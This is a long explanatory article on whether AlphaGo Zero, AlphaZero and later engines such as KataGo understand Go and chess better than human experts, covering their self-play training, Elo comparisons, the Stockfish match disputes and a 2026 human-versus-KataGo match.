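# Do superhuman game-playing programs such as AlphaZero show that machines can understand more than human experts?

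## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are board-game programs made by DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google. DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, in October 2017, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), that December. Both learned through self-play, meaning that each program played both sides of every game and learned from the results, without studying any games between people. Both reached what researchers call superhuman play, which is play that reliably beats the best human players.

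Go had long been the hardest of these games for computers. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on the methods behind the programs, that people considered Go a hallmark of human intelligence and creativity. Specialists in computer games thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. Then, in March 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

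Many people have drawn a large conclusion from these programs. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

1. The programs beat every human expert.
2. Their play contradicts what experts believe about the game, and the programs are right.
3. Therefore the programs understand the game better than the experts do.
4. Therefore machines can come to understand more than human experts in other fields too, including science and creative work.

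People close to the programs have made many of these claims in public. David Silver, who led the research, said in a video quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* that AlphaGo Zero "has understood all of the Go knowledge that has been accumulated by humans" and had then found new knowledge of its own. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, were more careful about other fields, writing that breakthroughs could follow if similar techniques worked on "other structured problems", such as protein folding or the search for new materials. Silver's later goal was broader: according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he left to build a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used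 AlphaGo Zero's three-day rise to superhuman play in an argument about how fast AI ability in general could grow.

Whether the programs beat every expert and whether their unorthodox moves are good are both empirical questions, but the evidence is less direct than it may sound. AlphaZero's standing in Go, for example, rests on a chain of results between programs. It beat AlphaGo Zero, which had beaten the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol (Quanta Magazine, 2018). Disputed moves also cannot be checked against perfect play, which would choose a best possible move in every legal position, because nobody has worked it out for chess or full-sized Go. Superhuman play may still contain errors. To decide whether an expert or a program chose better, analysts have to look at who wins from the resulting positions or evaluate them with another strong program.

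The programs don't contradict experts on everything. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes some of AlphaZero's chess moves as beyond the comprehension of the smartest people, but also says that its play mostly agreed with human theory.

Inferring better understanding from better play requires an argument, because the same match score could have different causes. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of what AlphaZero could teach chess grandmasters, lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning over what people already know, and knowledge that people do not yet have. Extending the claim to other fields also requires an argument, because it depends on what those fields have in common with board games. AlphaZero's success at several games offers some support, but it is limited. DeepMind used the same learning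 method for Go and chess but trained a separate copy for each game, so nothing one copy learned about Go carried over to chess.

### The games

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it was placed unless the opponent captures it. An empty point next to a stone is called a liberty, and connected stones of one colour share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. The aim is to control more territory than the opponent by the end, which mostly means surrounding more empty points. Captured stones or stones still on the board also count, depending on the scoring rules. Capturing stones is useful, but a player can capture many and still lose.

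Most Go games begin in the corners, where the edges of the board help to enclose territory. Over centuries, experts settled on sequences of corner moves, called joseki, that they regard as fair to both sides. Students memorise joseki much as chess students memorise openings. Because joseki rest on expert judgement and are not required by the rules, a program can show that one is mistaken.

A ladder is a chase that ends in a capture. The attacker reduces a stone to one liberty. The defender extends it and gains a second liberty, the attacker takes one away again, and the stones zigzag across the board. If the path is clear, the defender runs out of room at the edge and loses the whole chain. If one of the defender's stones is in the right place along the path, the chain can connect to it and escape. Beginners learn ladders early because each move leaves one obvious reply and the pattern is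 easy to follow, but the outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

Go players can also measure a difference in strength by the number of handicap stones that makes a game even. The weaker player places these extra stones on the board before the game starts. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida after receiving four handicap stones. Two years later, AlphaGo beat a professional with no handicap.

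Chess players win by checkmate, but they keep a rough measure of who is ahead by giving each piece a value. A pawn is worth 1, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The total is a player's "material". These values are a rule of thumb, meaning expert advice that usually leads to good moves and that people follow without proof. Programmers wrote such values into the older chess programs, including Stockfish, the champion program that AlphaZero played against. AlphaZero started without them, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero* that it seems to place less weight on material. An interviewee described to MIT Technology Review a game in which AlphaZero gave up four pawns in a row (worth more than a knight by the usual count) and offered a fifth, while Stockfish rated its own position as winning.

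Shogi resembles chess on a larger board, except that a captured piece changes sides and its captor may later drop it back into play.

### Elo ratings

Chess and Go players commonly compare their strength on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts an average score. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's rating, then:

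expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

Two players with equal ratings should each average half a point per game. For a player rated 400 points higher than the opponent, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which is 91 points from 100 games. The gap between people and machines in chess was already larger in 2017. Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* put Magnus Carlsen, then the best human player, at about 2,800 and the top chess programs at about 3,400. Rated 600 points lower, Carlsen could expect roughly 3 points from 100 games against them.

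Elo ratings are hard to compare across games. A rating describes a player's results against a particular pool of opponents, so a Go player rated 3,700 is not "better" than a chess player rated 2,800. Even the gaps between ratings are hard to compare. Strong chess players draw many of their games, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that these draws tend to compress the scale relative to shogi or Go. Draws may therefore partly explain why the gap between AlphaGo Zero and the best human is, according to the Queensland Brain Institute, "far bigger" than the one in chess.

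### The programs

DeepMind built several versions of AlphaGo that learned in different ways, though popular accounts often treat them as one program. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee are named after the professionals they played.

| Program | Year | Games | Learned from human games? | Best known for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 2015 | Go | Yes | Beating Fan Hui, the European champion |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | Go | Yes | Beating Lee Sedol |
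| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | Go | Yes | Beating Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Go | No | Surpassing the earlier versions through self-play alone |
| AlphaZero | 2017–2018 | Go, chess, shogi | No | Beating a leading program in each game |

What the evidence can support depends partly on the fourth column. Silver and Hassabis explain that the versions before AlphaGo Zero first trained on thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals, then improved from there. One of these versions, AlphaGo Lee, played the most famous machine move in Go, Move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) says that a move in that match violated thousand-year-old Go wisdom, and Silver and colleagues cite Move 37 when they discuss what AlphaZero can teach. But because AlphaGo Lee had learned from human games, its moves are not evidence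 of what a program can find without them.

Move 37 supports the narrower claim that a program can start by imitating experts and then go beyond them. This is the interpretation given in a DeepMind retrospective in Soha's *Từ "Nước đi 37" chấn động toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese news article. People often quote Ke Jie's remark that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" in support of the larger conclusion, but the same caution applies because he was responding to AlphaGo Master, which had also learned from human games.

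Even for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, "without human games" is a safer description than "without human knowledge". Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, because human knowledge went into the design of its algorithm. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind gave this objection some support in their 2017 paper, where they wrote that Go suits the type of neural network they used because its rules are the same all over the board and depend on which points are next to each other. They added that chess and shogi are arguably a worse fit. AlphaZero's success in those games suggests that the network did not have to match the rules closely, but people still designed the learning method and supplied the rules.

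### Three senses of "understanding"

The argument above moves from playing better to understanding better, and people use the second phrase to mean at least three things.

*Understanding as performance* means reliably making better decisions in a field. If a professional and a program each choose a move in the same thousand Go openings, and the program's choices lead to more wins, then the program understands Go openings better in this sense. A large enough set of results would settle which of them understands more, even if nobody knew how the program reached its choices.

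*Understanding as grasp* means representing what makes a decision good, so that one can still decide well when the situation changes. For example, suppose one Go player has memorised a corner position in which starting a ladder wins a stone, and another has worked out that the ladder succeeds only if its path across the board is clear. Both choose the right move until a defending stone appears in the path. The player who relied on memory then starts the ladder anyway and fails, while the player who knows the condition looks for another move. Match results are weak evidence of grasp if the matches rarely contain such changes. Researchers can learn more by altering the situation or by looking inside the network, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) does in its search for human chess concepts. AlphaZero's developers, Silver and colleagues, acknowledge that AI systems with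 very high skill at one task often fail when the task changes slightly.

*Understanding as explanation* means being able to say why a decision is good in a way that others can learn from. A Go teacher might tell a student that a joseki is a poor choice because it builds strength facing an opponent's solid wall, where strength has little use. The student can then apply that reason in games the teacher has never seen. REINS's *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a blog post from a European research project on intelligent systems, denies that AlphaGo Zero has this kind of understanding. The post argues that people have discussed and written down what they know about Go, while the program's knowledge is implicit and others can access it only by playing against the program.

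People often have some of these abilities without the others. A strong player may choose moves by feel and struggle to explain them, and a good teacher may lose to her own students. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine*, was similarly inclined to credit AlphaZero with grasp but not explanation. He wrote that the program appears to have discovered important principles of chess but "can't share that understanding with us", at least not yet.

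Other statements use "understand" without making its sense clear. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) reports a widespread feeling among chess players that AlphaZero "had somehow understood" aspects of the game that people had overlooked. The interviewee in MIT Technology Review said of the four-pawn game that AlphaZero "understands it's better to have the position than the four pawns". If the claim is that AlphaZero makes good decisions about when to give up pawns, the evidence is its results in many such games. If the claim is that the network represents what made the position worth four pawns, a useful test would be to remove that advantage, change the rest of the board as little as possible, and see whether AlphaZero still gives up the pawns.

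## How did the programs learn without human games?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero each combine a neural network, which makes a quick judgement of a position, with a tree search, which looks ahead before choosing a move. During training, the search uses the network's judgements to find better moves than the network would pick alone. The network then learns to predict what the search found, which improves later searches.

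Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the method for AlphaGo Zero. Its network is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, which the formulas below write as θ. The input is the Go board: where both players' stones are now, where they were in the previous seven positions, and whose turn it is. The network needs this short history because Go forbids certain repetitions, and the stones on the board don't reveal whether a move would repeat an earlier position. It returns two outputs:

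- The policy, p, gives a probability to each of 362 moves (the 361 points on the board, plus passing).
- The value, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player about to move. A value near +1 means a likely win, and a value near −1 a likely loss.

### The training loop

1. The network starts with random weights, so its first policies and values are meaningless.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, guided by p and v, and the search produces a new set of move probabilities, π.
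3. The program picks its move using π, and play continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the result, z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. AlphaZero adds 0 for a draw.
4. The program saves every position from the game together with its π and its z.
5. A training procedure adjusts the weights so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
6. The improved network plays the next games, and the loop repeats.

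Training never compares the program's moves with human play. The only outside information about which moves are good comes from the rules, which determine who won.

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. The program generated the games in batches of 25,000, and the training procedure drew positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. At regular intervals, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. DeepMind dropped this test for AlphaZero, which updates a single network continuously.

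### How the search finds better moves

For each move in training, AlphaGo Zero's search ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, and AlphaZero's ran 800. A simulation starts from the current board, follows moves through positions the search has already examined, and stops at the first new one. The network evaluates that position, and the search includes the value in a running average for each move along the path.

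Older Go programs judged a new position by quickly playing the game to the end, often with random moves. These playouts gave Monte Carlo tree search its name. AlphaGo Zero relies on v instead, so Plaat calls the name a misnomer.

At each step of a simulation, the search has to decide which move to follow. It chooses the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c·P·√(total visits)/(1 + visits)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move. P is the probability the network's policy assigns to this move. "Visits" counts how often the search has followed this move, and "total visits" counts how often it has followed any move from the same position. The constant c controls how much the search explores.

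The second part of the formula is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The search mostly follows the network's policy at first and its own averages later.

Suppose c is 1, a position has three candidate moves, and the search has made 100 visits so far:

| Move | P | Q | Visits | Exploration bonus | Score |
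|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 80 | 0.60 × 10/81 ≈ 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.02 × 10/5 = 0.04 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.38 × 10/17 ≈ 0.22 | 0.27 |

The network gave B a probability of only 2%, but the four simulations that tried it reached good positions. B now has the highest score, so the next simulation follows it.

If the fifth simulation finds a strong reply further down that path and the new position gets a value of −0.60, B's average falls from 0.40 to 0.20. Its score drops to about 0.23, and the search turns to C. If the new positions continue to get good values, the search keeps returning to B and examines it more deeply.

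The formula also explains how B got its first visit. An untried move has a Q of 0 and no visits, so its score is P·√(total visits). For B, that would be 0.20 after 100 total visits, which is higher than A's 0.17. A low probability therefore delays a move but doesn't rule it out.

A move with a probability of 0.0001 would score only 0.004 as an untried move, even after the search had visited the position 1,600 times. To get the search to try some of these moves, DeepMind added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search during self-play. Three quarters of P comes from the network and one quarter from the noise. If the noise for this move is 0.2, its P rises to about 0.05, and the search will probably try it. Most moves tried this way are bad, and the search soon abandons them.

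When a search averages over many positions, errors in the network's values tend to cancel out. Stockfish and other traditional chess programs instead use alpha-beta search, which works out the value a position would have if both sides chose the best-looking moves. Silver and colleagues point out that this method can carry the largest error in the search tree up to the choice of move.

### How a new move enters the repertoire

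When the search ends, AlphaGo Zero turns the visit counts into π. If B has received 900 of the 1,600 visits, its share is 900/1,600, or about 0.56. That number becomes B's training target, although the network had given the move a probability of 0.02. (This applies to the first 30 moves of a game, when AlphaGo Zero picks moves in proportion to their visits. Later in the game, virtually all the probability goes to the most visited move.)

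The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term, (z − v)², penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.40 and the player won, the penalty is (1 − 0.40)², or 0.36. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.40)², or 1.96. One game is weak evidence, since a player can win despite a bad move. Over many games, though, the value with the smallest average penalty is the average result. If players win 70% of the games from a certain kind of position and lose the rest, the average result is 0.70 − 0.30, or 0.40.

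The second term, −π·log p, penalises differences between the network's policy and the search. Suppose A ends with 500 visits and C with 200. The search probabilities are then about 0.31 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.13 for C. With the network's old probabilities of 0.60, 0.02 and 0.38, this term is about 2.48, nearly all of it from B. It is smallest, at about 0.95, when the network's probabilities match those of the search. Training raises the probability of B, both here and in positions that the network processes in a similar way, but it doesn't reach the search's probabilities in one step, because each update is small and has to fit thousands of positions at once.

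The last term, c‖θ‖², keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising individual games. This c is a separate constant from the c in the search rule.

The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with a higher P for B, so it tries the move earlier and can spend more simulations on what follows. In this way, a move that no person has played can become a regular part of the program's game. But if B leads to losses in later games, the network learns lower values for the positions that follow it, B's average falls, and the search visits it less.

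Plaat explains that programs can learn from random play because self-play produces its own curriculum. A beginner faces another beginner, so simple skills are enough to win, and the problems get harder only as the program improves. The self-play games reported by Silver and colleagues fit this account. After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human novice. By 19 hours it was playing for territory and had learned the basics of keeping groups of stones alive. By 70 hours its games involved several battles at once, and one game was won by half a point.

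Earlier researchers had warned that programs trained by self-play might cycle through the same strategies or forget what they had learned, but AlphaGo Zero improved steadily. Plaat attributes this to the noise, the large number of games and the small training steps. He adds that outside groups have found the results hard to reproduce without a lot of tuning. DeepMind's repeated runs of AlphaZero all reached similar strength, and later engines such as KataGo use the same basic loop.

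### Human games compared with self-play

DeepMind tested whether AlphaGo Zero would have learned better from human games. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in games played on KGS, an online Go server. They then compared a player using this network with the self-taught one.

The human-trained player was stronger at first. The self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours and finished much stronger.

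The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves. On a separate set of professional games, it gave the highest probability to the move actually played in 54.3% of positions, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. The paper's text says the human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win those games, but the published error for that network is higher, at 0.207 against 0.177 for the self-taught one. If those figures are right, the self-taught network was better at judging the positions.

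Imitation limits a network because its targets are the moves experts chose, even when better moves exist. If every expert in the data chooses A from moves A, B and C, the target for A is 1 and the target for B is 0. The loss falls as the network moves probability away from B, even if B would win more games. The experts never played B, so the data contain no results from it that could correct the experts. In self-play, the target for B depends on where the move leads. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist who did not work on AlphaGo Zero, said in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* that with imitation, "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans".

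Programs that learn from human games can partly overcome this limit. A network that learns from thousands of players may avoid mistakes that only a few of them make, and adding a tree search makes it stronger. AlphaGo Lee also learned from its own games, which took it beyond imitation. Human choices hold a program back when they are its only guide to which moves to consider.

Self-play has limits too. A network has a fixed size, a search has a fixed number of simulations, and the program learns only from positions that come up when it plays itself.

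The KGS games in the training data were amateur games, so a network trained on a similar number of professional games might have done better. The experiment also tested only pure imitation and pure self-play, while many programs have combined them. The closest example of a combination is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It lost a match to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. But AlphaGo Master also used hand-made descriptions of the board and fast playouts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

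AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is even weaker evidence about the effect of human data, because the two programs had very different networks. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same set of games, switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and combining policy and value in one network added roughly another 600. A program that learned from human games could have used both improvements.

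### What people still supplied

Silver and Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo Zero's method "is no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", but people still had to supply a lot before the first game could start.

The programs received a perfect description of the game's rules. They used it to list the legal moves, work out the position after each move in a search, and score finished games. For chess and shogi, the designers also had to encode details such as castling rights and captured pieces.

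People invented the search method, Monte Carlo tree search, and built it into the programs. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used an automatic procedure to tune the search settings for the strongest self-play. AlphaZero's settings were the same across all three games, except for the amount of exploration noise and the schedule for the size of its training steps.

The programs used convolutional networks, a design from image recognition that applies the same pattern detectors all over the board. A network that learns a pattern in one corner of a Go board can therefore recognize it in the other three without further training.

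Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change how good the position is for either player. AlphaGo Zero's designers used this symmetry to turn each training position into eight. They also rotated or reflected positions at random during the search.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to generate its self-play games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. With only one first-generation chip, generating the games would have taken around 5 years for chess and nearly 180 years for Go.

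These contributions are the basis of Gary Marcus's objection that the programs were not blank slates. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats the abilities of any mind or machine as the product of four things: its built-in algorithms, its built-in ways of representing the world, its built-in knowledge and its experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. He argues that AlphaGo Zero had a lot of the other three. Its designers built in the tree search, the convolutional layers, the structure of the board, the rules and the use of symmetry. Many of the researchers also knew Go well, and Fan Hui, the European champion, co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper.

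Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games without built-in rules, tree search or a special representation of each game. He suspects that the earlier system would have failed at Go. If so, part of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from its extra built-in structure, and the program illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". He concludes that success at Go, chess and shogi gives little reason to expect the same machinery to work on very different problems.

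Marcus didn't test the Atari system on Go, so that step of his argument is a guess, though a plausible one.

Marcus is right about what the designers built in, but none of it is advice on how to play well. Silver and colleagues published a list of the knowledge each program used, and neither list includes anything about which legal moves are better. The rules apply equally to good and bad players, and rotating a Go board doesn't change how good a move is. Earlier Go programs had all relied on the advice never to fill in one's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero's designers left out even this, so the program was free to make this usually disastrous move and had to learn from results when to avoid it.

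Marcus notes that the program might need retraining from scratch to play Go with a different goal, such as trying to lose. The designers could keep the same search method, network design and symmetries, and would only need to reverse the results so that the loser got +1. The built-in parts let the program learn the game efficiently, but its preference for winning moves comes from the results of self-play.

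Later programs also worked without some of the items on Marcus's list. AlphaZero did not use Go's symmetries, but Silver and colleagues report that it still won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero after both programs had trained for the same number of steps. The exact format for describing moves to the network also mattered little, since training was only slightly slower and the final result almost the same when DeepMind tried a simpler format for chess and shogi.

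MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, learned its own model of how each game works and used it to search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules, and set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games. Marcus had expected that a program handling both board games and video games would need more built-in machinery than a program handling only one kind. MuZero partly supports his view, because it kept the tree search and added a way to learn the model. It also needed a working game to learn from. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that MuZero can plan without consulting the real game but still has to make its actual moves there.

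## How far ahead of the best people are they?

DeepMind has never reported a match between a person and AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, so any estimate of their lead over people depends on their games against other programs. In Go, these results suggest a very large lead. In chess, older engines were already far stronger than the best people, and AlphaZero improved on them by a smaller margin.

### Go

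AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The following January, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, and later that year it beat Ke Jie 3–0 (Yangcheng Evening News, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Nobody took handicap stones in these matches, which are the last results in the chain that involve people.

Silver and colleagues then played AlphaGo Zero against its predecessors. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Both programs had the same thinking time as in the match against Lee Sedol, but AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 TPUs and AlphaGo Lee on 48. DeepMind also trained a larger network from scratch for 40 days, during which it played 29 million games against itself. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

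A score of 100–0 shows that one player is much stronger, but it doesn't show how much stronger. A player about 600 Elo points ahead has a 97% chance of winning each game, and would win 100 in a row about 5% of the time. DeepMind ran a separate tournament to calculate its ratings, with the 40-day version playing at five seconds a move.

| Program | Elo rating | Predicted score for AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
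| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 5,185 | – |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 87% |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 99.98% |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | more than 99.99% |

The last column comes from the Elo formula given earlier. Silver and colleagues give a slightly different formula, but their statement that a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning fits the usual one. The 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master implies a score of 87%, close to the 89% in the actual match. The 1,446-point lead over AlphaGo Lee implies about one loss in 4,100 games. This last figure is an extrapolation, because the two programs never played that many games.

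Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its tree search. Without the search, its network, always playing the move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's.

Two matches, AlphaGo Fan against Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee against Lee Sedol, connect these ratings to human players. Silver and colleagues included them because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". Related programs can share weaknesses, and a new version that learns to exploit them may easily beat the old one without improving as much against other opponents.

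Five games are too few to estimate a rating difference reliably. Taken alone, Lee Sedol's 4–1 defeat suggests that AlphaGo Lee was about 240 Elo points stronger. If he had won one more game, the estimate would have been about 70.

*truth from zero* (2017), a blog post written soon after AlphaZero appeared, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 rating points above the best human players. With a gap of 1,500 points, the best player in the world could expect to win about one game in 5,600. The true gap may be quite different, but even if it were only half as large, the best player would win only about one game in 76.

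AlphaZero's position is less certain. It scored 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which puts it about 80 Elo points ahead. DeepMind didn't report any games between AlphaZero and either AlphaGo Master or the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, so the results don't show that AlphaZero was the strongest of DeepMind's Go programs.

### Chess, shogi and the dispute over Stockfish

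Machines passed people in chess long before AlphaZero. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving over the next two decades. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* collects the reactions of eight top grandmasters to AlphaZero's first results. One of them, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, said, "I wouldn't even dream of winning one game against Stockfish." AlphaZero's chess results therefore measure its lead over Stockfish, which people already couldn't beat.

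In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported a 100-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of the 28 playing white, which moves first. Stockfish's supporters soon objected to the conditions, and DeepMind ran a longer match in early 2018.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per player, plus 15 seconds per move |
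| Stockfish's search threads | 64 | 44 |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Lead in Elo points | about 100 | about 52 |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, complained to Doggers about several conditions of the 2017 match. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it spend extra time on critical positions, which was useless because the match gave it a fixed minute per move. It ran with more search threads (searches in parallel) than anyone had properly tested. Its hash table, the memory in which it stores positions it has already analysed, was much too small for that many threads. The version was also a year old. Romstad believed there would have been many more draws under normal conditions. Some people went further, and according to chess24, the criticism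 implied that Stockfish might still have won a fair match.

DeepMind addressed most of these complaints in the 2018 match. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it used Stockfish's settings from the final of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, a major tournament for chess programs. Stockfish also had access to tables of perfect play for every ending with six or fewer pieces.

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% of games. AlphaZero's lead in Elo points fell by about half. DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero between the matches, so the better conditions may not explain the whole change. But AlphaZero still won 155 games and lost only 6, which is hard to attribute to a badly configured opponent.

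To address the age of the Stockfish version it had used, DeepMind ran a further match against a development version from January 2018. Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, reports almost identical results. AlphaZero also played a variant of Stockfish with a strong opening book, a store of prepared first moves. The book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played Black, but not enough to win the match.

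Hikaru Nakamura, another of the grandmasters Doggers interviewed, objected to the difference in hardware. As he understood it, AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. But the 5,000 chips that generated AlphaZero's training games were not used in the matches. Silver and colleagues state that AlphaZero played on one machine with 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores, and that each TPU was roughly as fast as a graphics card that anyone could buy. Stockfish also had 44 cores, but it couldn't use TPUs.

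AlphaZero and Stockfish can't be compared exactly because they need such different hardware. Romstad called it "a comparison of apples to orangutans". DeepMind tested AlphaZero with less thinking time than Stockfish. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when it had 30 times as much as AlphaZero. A moderate difference in hardware is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The remaining weakness is that DeepMind ran all of these matches itself and released only 210 of the games against Stockfish.

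In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, which implies a lead of at least 400 rating points. The strongest shogi programs had only recently started to beat human champions.

### Engines since AlphaZero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so chess and Go players use other engines. Romstad suggested in 2017 that volunteers might pool their computers to train a similar program. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero did this, and by the end of 2018 it was competing with Stockfish in Chess.com's computer championship.

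Stockfish's developers then adopted part of the new approach. In 2020 they gave it a small neural network for evaluating positions, which they later trained largely on data from Leela. They eventually removed the handwritten evaluation rules but kept the alpha-beta search. AlphaZero's 52-point lead was over the Stockfish of its time. Today's Stockfish is much stronger than the versions AlphaZero played and would probably beat it.

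KataGo is the leading open-source Go engine. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* credits it to David Wu, an American computer scientist who refined AlphaZero's self-play method. KataGo estimates both the final margin in points and the chance of winning, which makes it useful for training. Wu also supplied a few hand-made inputs, including the number of liberties a group has and whether a ladder would capture it. These inputs don't recommend moves, but they give KataGo some information that AlphaGo Zero had to learn to work out from the board alone.

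### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. The event marked the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's match. Lee had played on even terms, but Shin received two handicap stones, worth a head start of about 18 points.

Shin chose the handicap himself. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", but he thought that three stones would give him the advantage. Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026), however, reports that even top professionals struggle to beat KataGo with three stones, and that most people in the Go world would have counted a single win for Shin as a success. KataGo had also beaten professionals who took four stones, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존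 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*.

Shin had five hours per game, and 30 seconds a move once that ran out. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and couldn't compute during Shin's turns. It ran on four consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards, in a system built by the online Go platform Tygem. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, it could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo upset this plan with its second move, an unusual approach to one of his corner stones. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but he hadn't prepared for it and said it made a month of work useless. He lost the lead in a fight on the lower side of the board, where he tried to split two of KataGo's groups. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right corner. He resigned after 245 moves,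 almost 29 points behind, with nearly two hours left on his clock.

Two days later, Shin steered the second game into a very long joseki that professionals had studied with AI programs, and he played it without a mistake. After 53 moves and less than six minutes, the sequence had settled about a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to complicate the game. In the middle of the game he stopped playing cautiously and cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two. The broadcast's estimate of his winning chances dipped to 89% during the fight that followed, but he won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

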